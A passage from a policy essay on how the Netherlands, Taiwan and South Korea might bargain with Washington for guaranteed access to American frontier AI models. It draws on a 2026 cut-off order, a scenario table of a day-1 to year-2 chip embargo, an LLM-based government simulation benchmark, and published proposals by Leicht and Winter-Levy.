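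The order's legality is less clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model over the internet exports anything, since the user sees the model's answers but not its weights. The provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a few listed countries, but he applied it to every foreigner. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised some of these points, but it would be little help to an ally because a court would rule long after the models had become unavailable.

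Allied governments responded by asking for better access. At the G7 summit in Evian the following Monday, representatives of several members suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Two days later, President Macron took up the idea with other leaders and the heads of the AI companies (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Brussels accepted that the risks justified some restrictions but objected to discrimination against trusted partners, Euronews (2026) reported. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, instead warned against relying on a few American providers (Fortune (2026)).

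The trusted-partners idea was based on friendship and did not depend on anything the allies could withhold. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which could withhold the most, are not members of the G7. Washington also faced pressure at home. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions an open letter in which more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic and Lutnick credited the new safeguards with ending the dispute.

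### Installed chips and future supply

Anthropic switched off its models within hours and had Fable 5 running again a day after the controls ended. The allies have no way to apply pressure that quickly. If Taiwan stopped shipping AI chips, every accelerator already in an American data centre would keep working, probably for years. A ban on new EUV machines would take even longer to have an effect.

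The delay is shorter than it sounds, though, because so much of the industry's capacity is new. Suppose, for simplicity, that American computing power for AI doubles every year. If new chips stopped arriving, the United States would have 84 per cent of the capacity it would otherwise have had after three months, 50 per cent after a year, and 25 per cent after two years. Existing capacity would keep running, but companies that had planned to train their next models with twice the computing power would have to do without the increase.

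Cutting off foreign users would partly make up for such a shortage by freeing the computers that had served them for American customers or for training. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* lists this among the reasons an exporter might restrict supply even without a political dispute. The developers would lose foreign revenue, but in a chip shortage they could probably sell the same capacity at home.

An ally can weaken American leverage by running American models in data centres on its own soil. If the ally held a working copy, Washington could not shut it off by ordering the developers in San Francisco to cut access. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that such a copy would soon fall behind without updates, and that the hardware needs maintenance and replacement from supply chains that Washington controls. A local copy therefore gives an ally time, which is what it would need most if its own pressure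 on Washington took months to work.

### Day 1, month 3 and year 2

Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea jointly offer to forgo their own frontier models if Washington guarantees them access to the best American ones. Washington refuses, and each side begins to withhold what the other needs.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The three governments stop exports of EUV machines, AI logic dies and HBM to American customers | Assumed: Taiwan announced chip controls against South Africa, but no ally has tried this on the United States |
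| Day 1 | Washington orders American developers to cut off users in the three countries | Partly documented: the June order worked within hours, but covered two models and all foreigners |
| Month 3 | Few new AI chips reach American data centres | Inferred: buyers were already short of memory and packaging, so stocks are probably thin |
| Month 3 | Washington blocks American parts, software and service for ASML and the allied fabs | Documented against Chinese companies, assumed against allies |
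| Year 2 | New American plants replace some packaging and logic dies, but much less of the memory | Inferred from replacement times and construction plans |
| Year 2 | Allied fabs produce less, and their countries rely on Chinese or European models | Assumed |

By the evening of day 1, people in Seoul, Taipei and Amsterdam would lose the best models. They could turn to open models, which anyone can download and run, though Leicht judges these to be usually a generation behind. American data centres would be unaffected that day, but investors would react, and share prices on both sides would probably fall long before any computer stood idle. Falling share prices could matter more to Washington than the missing chips, since President Trump dropped his tariff threat over Greenland just after American shares fell.

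By month 3, the stoppage could have delayed some $185 billion of American investment at the 2026 rate. The allies would suffer unequally. The Korean memory makers could switch to ordinary memory and sell it at shortage prices, and TSMC could get by on selling chips for phones and PCs as long as Washington let its customers buy them and its fabs get parts. ASML would be worst off, without its light sources from San Diego. Each government would have a reason to consider a separate deal if Washington offered one.

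A two-year quarrel would leave the United States with perhaps a quarter of the computing power it had planned. The allies would lack the newest American models, though those models would also have improved more slowly for lack of chips. China, which nobody had embargoed, would have used the time to catch up. Both sides could foresee this from the start, so I expect they would settle well before then.

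The first step in this scenario is the least certain. It requires three allied governments to order chipmakers, on the same day, to stop supplying the United States, and no allied government has ever given such an order.

### What simulated governments did

No such contest has happened, so some researchers have tried simulating a similar one. Le, Bui and colleagues had language models play 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, TSMC, Taiwan and the EU. They gave each actor a record of its past behaviour, aims and limits. *GPS-BENCH*, which includes this simulation, is a September 2026 benchmark for predicting how people and institutions respond to policy.

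The actors rarely changed position over ten rounds of argument, doing so 1 time in 370 with the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13 times in 390 with Qwen2.5-72B. The American political actors wanted to expand the controls. Companies on both sides, the EU and the foreign toolmakers wanted to loosen them. Taiwan preferred to keep them as they were, because its security depends on its fabs remaining indispensable.

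The researchers then let the actors propose joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. The allies joined the American side in ventures such as a packaging line shared by the United States and Taiwan. When the researchers told every actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both the American and Chinese camps. One of these deals exchanged computing power for safety commitments, fairly close to the bargain described here, but the actors did not trade away the most advanced technology.

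An ally should give this result little weight. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the coalitions changed completely with the instructions. Both models were also trained on texts written after 2022, so they may have been repeating what the real allies did. The simulation treats ASML, Japan and South Korea as a single actor, which rules out the rivalry that might split an allied coalition. In the benchmark's wider tests, separate actors predicted who would gain or lose from a policy less accurately than a single model given all the information at once (0.65 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect).

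The simulation also concerned sales to China rather than the allies' own access to AI, and its actors were stubborn largely because of the interests the researchers had assigned them.

### What an agreement might contain

Most published proposals have the ally offer something useful instead of threatening an embargo. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends that such a country make an economic and a strategic contribution. The economic contribution is a sector profitable enough that American developers want to serve the country. The strategic one helps the United States compete with China, for example through German or Japanese industry or an even better supply of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. In return, the United States would guarantee access to computing power and civilian models, and extend its military protection to cover threats from AI. Leicht advises allies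 to negotiate early because their terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

Leicht thinks allies would waste their money on frontier AI, though he does not ask them to renounce it. On that view, the Netherlands would lose little by promising to renounce it, and could add the promise to a larger offer. It could hardly expect the promise alone to secure lasting access.

Leicht (2025) argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that if the United States restricts access to its best models, it will share them with countries that are both indispensable and trustworthy. Trustworthy countries are those that guard model weights, run secure data centres and enforce export controls. An ally that imposed an embargo would prove that it was indispensable but look much less trustworthy.

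Winter-Levy describes three strategies the United States could follow in the exchange. A "strategy of control" would keep the best AI within a small group of close allies. A "strategy of diffusion" would sell it as widely as possible, and a "strategy of leverage" would sell it country by country in return for concessions. Some supporters of leverage would ask only for AI security measures, such as accident reports, protection for model weights and checks on who rents data centres. Others would ask for almost anything, from military bases to votes at the United Nations.

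Winter-Levy had mainly the Gulf states in mind for such deals. The list of likely club members includes the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan but not Taiwan, so under a strategy of control those three might get access without a special bargain. Winter-Levy also warns that Washington could misjudge its strength and either give away valuable technology for small favours or ask for so much that customers turn to China.

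In their joint article, Winter-Levy and Leicht want Washington to stop using AI access as leverage for unrelated demands, and to sign trade deals that commit both sides to lasting access. Their example of what to avoid is from December 2025, when the United States reportedly suspended a technology agreement with the United Kingdom because of British food standards. Brookings proposes that middle powers also pool some of their own technology and buy from one another, so that they depend less on agreements with the United States.

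Every version relies on promises that one side could later break.

| Promise | How its maker could break it | How soon the other side would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gives access to its best models | Order developers to stop, ration computing power, or supply weaker versions | The same day for a cut-off, gradually for the rest |
| The United States supplies chips for the ally's data centres | Require licences or delay them | Months, because installed chips keep running |
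| The ally builds no frontier AI | Start training large models | Years, because it would start far behind |
| The ally supplies machines, logic dies and memory | Refuse export licences or serve American customers last | Weeks for dies and memory, years for EUV machines |

The ally would get the worse deal. Once its researchers had moved abroad and its data centres had gone to other uses, it would need years to revive a frontier project, whereas Washington could withdraw its side of the deal by letter. Even when Lutnick restored access in June, he kept the power to change the terms.

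Leicht suggests that countries guard against rising prices by being able to switch between developers, and against rationing by buying from several countries and running some models in their own data centres. A complete cut-off is harder to prepare for, and for that Leicht recommends secure computers for national defence and a friendly developer to fall back on, such as the French company Mistral. Having a fallback developer conflicts with a promise to forgo frontier AI, so the two sides would have to agree how good a fallback model could be, and raise the limit as the frontier advanced.

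Keeping a copy of the best American model in its own data centre would protect an ally better for a while. Washington would worry about theft, since whoever controls the building can more easily steal the weights. Winter-Levy raises this fear about the Gulf states. It should be weaker for the Netherlands or South Korea, but the June order covered close allies and rivals alike.

Leicht, writing before that order, called a complete cut-off a nuclear option that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. The allies at first reacted more mildly in June than this suggests, since several asked for more American AI within days. But the interruption was short and other American models still worked. A deliberate cut-off during a dispute would do more lasting damage to trust.

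The ally could respond to a broken promise by withholding chips or machines, if it still had a chokepoint by then. But such leverage may work only once, as *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, cautions. An ally that used it to get the agreement might have little left to enforce the terms.
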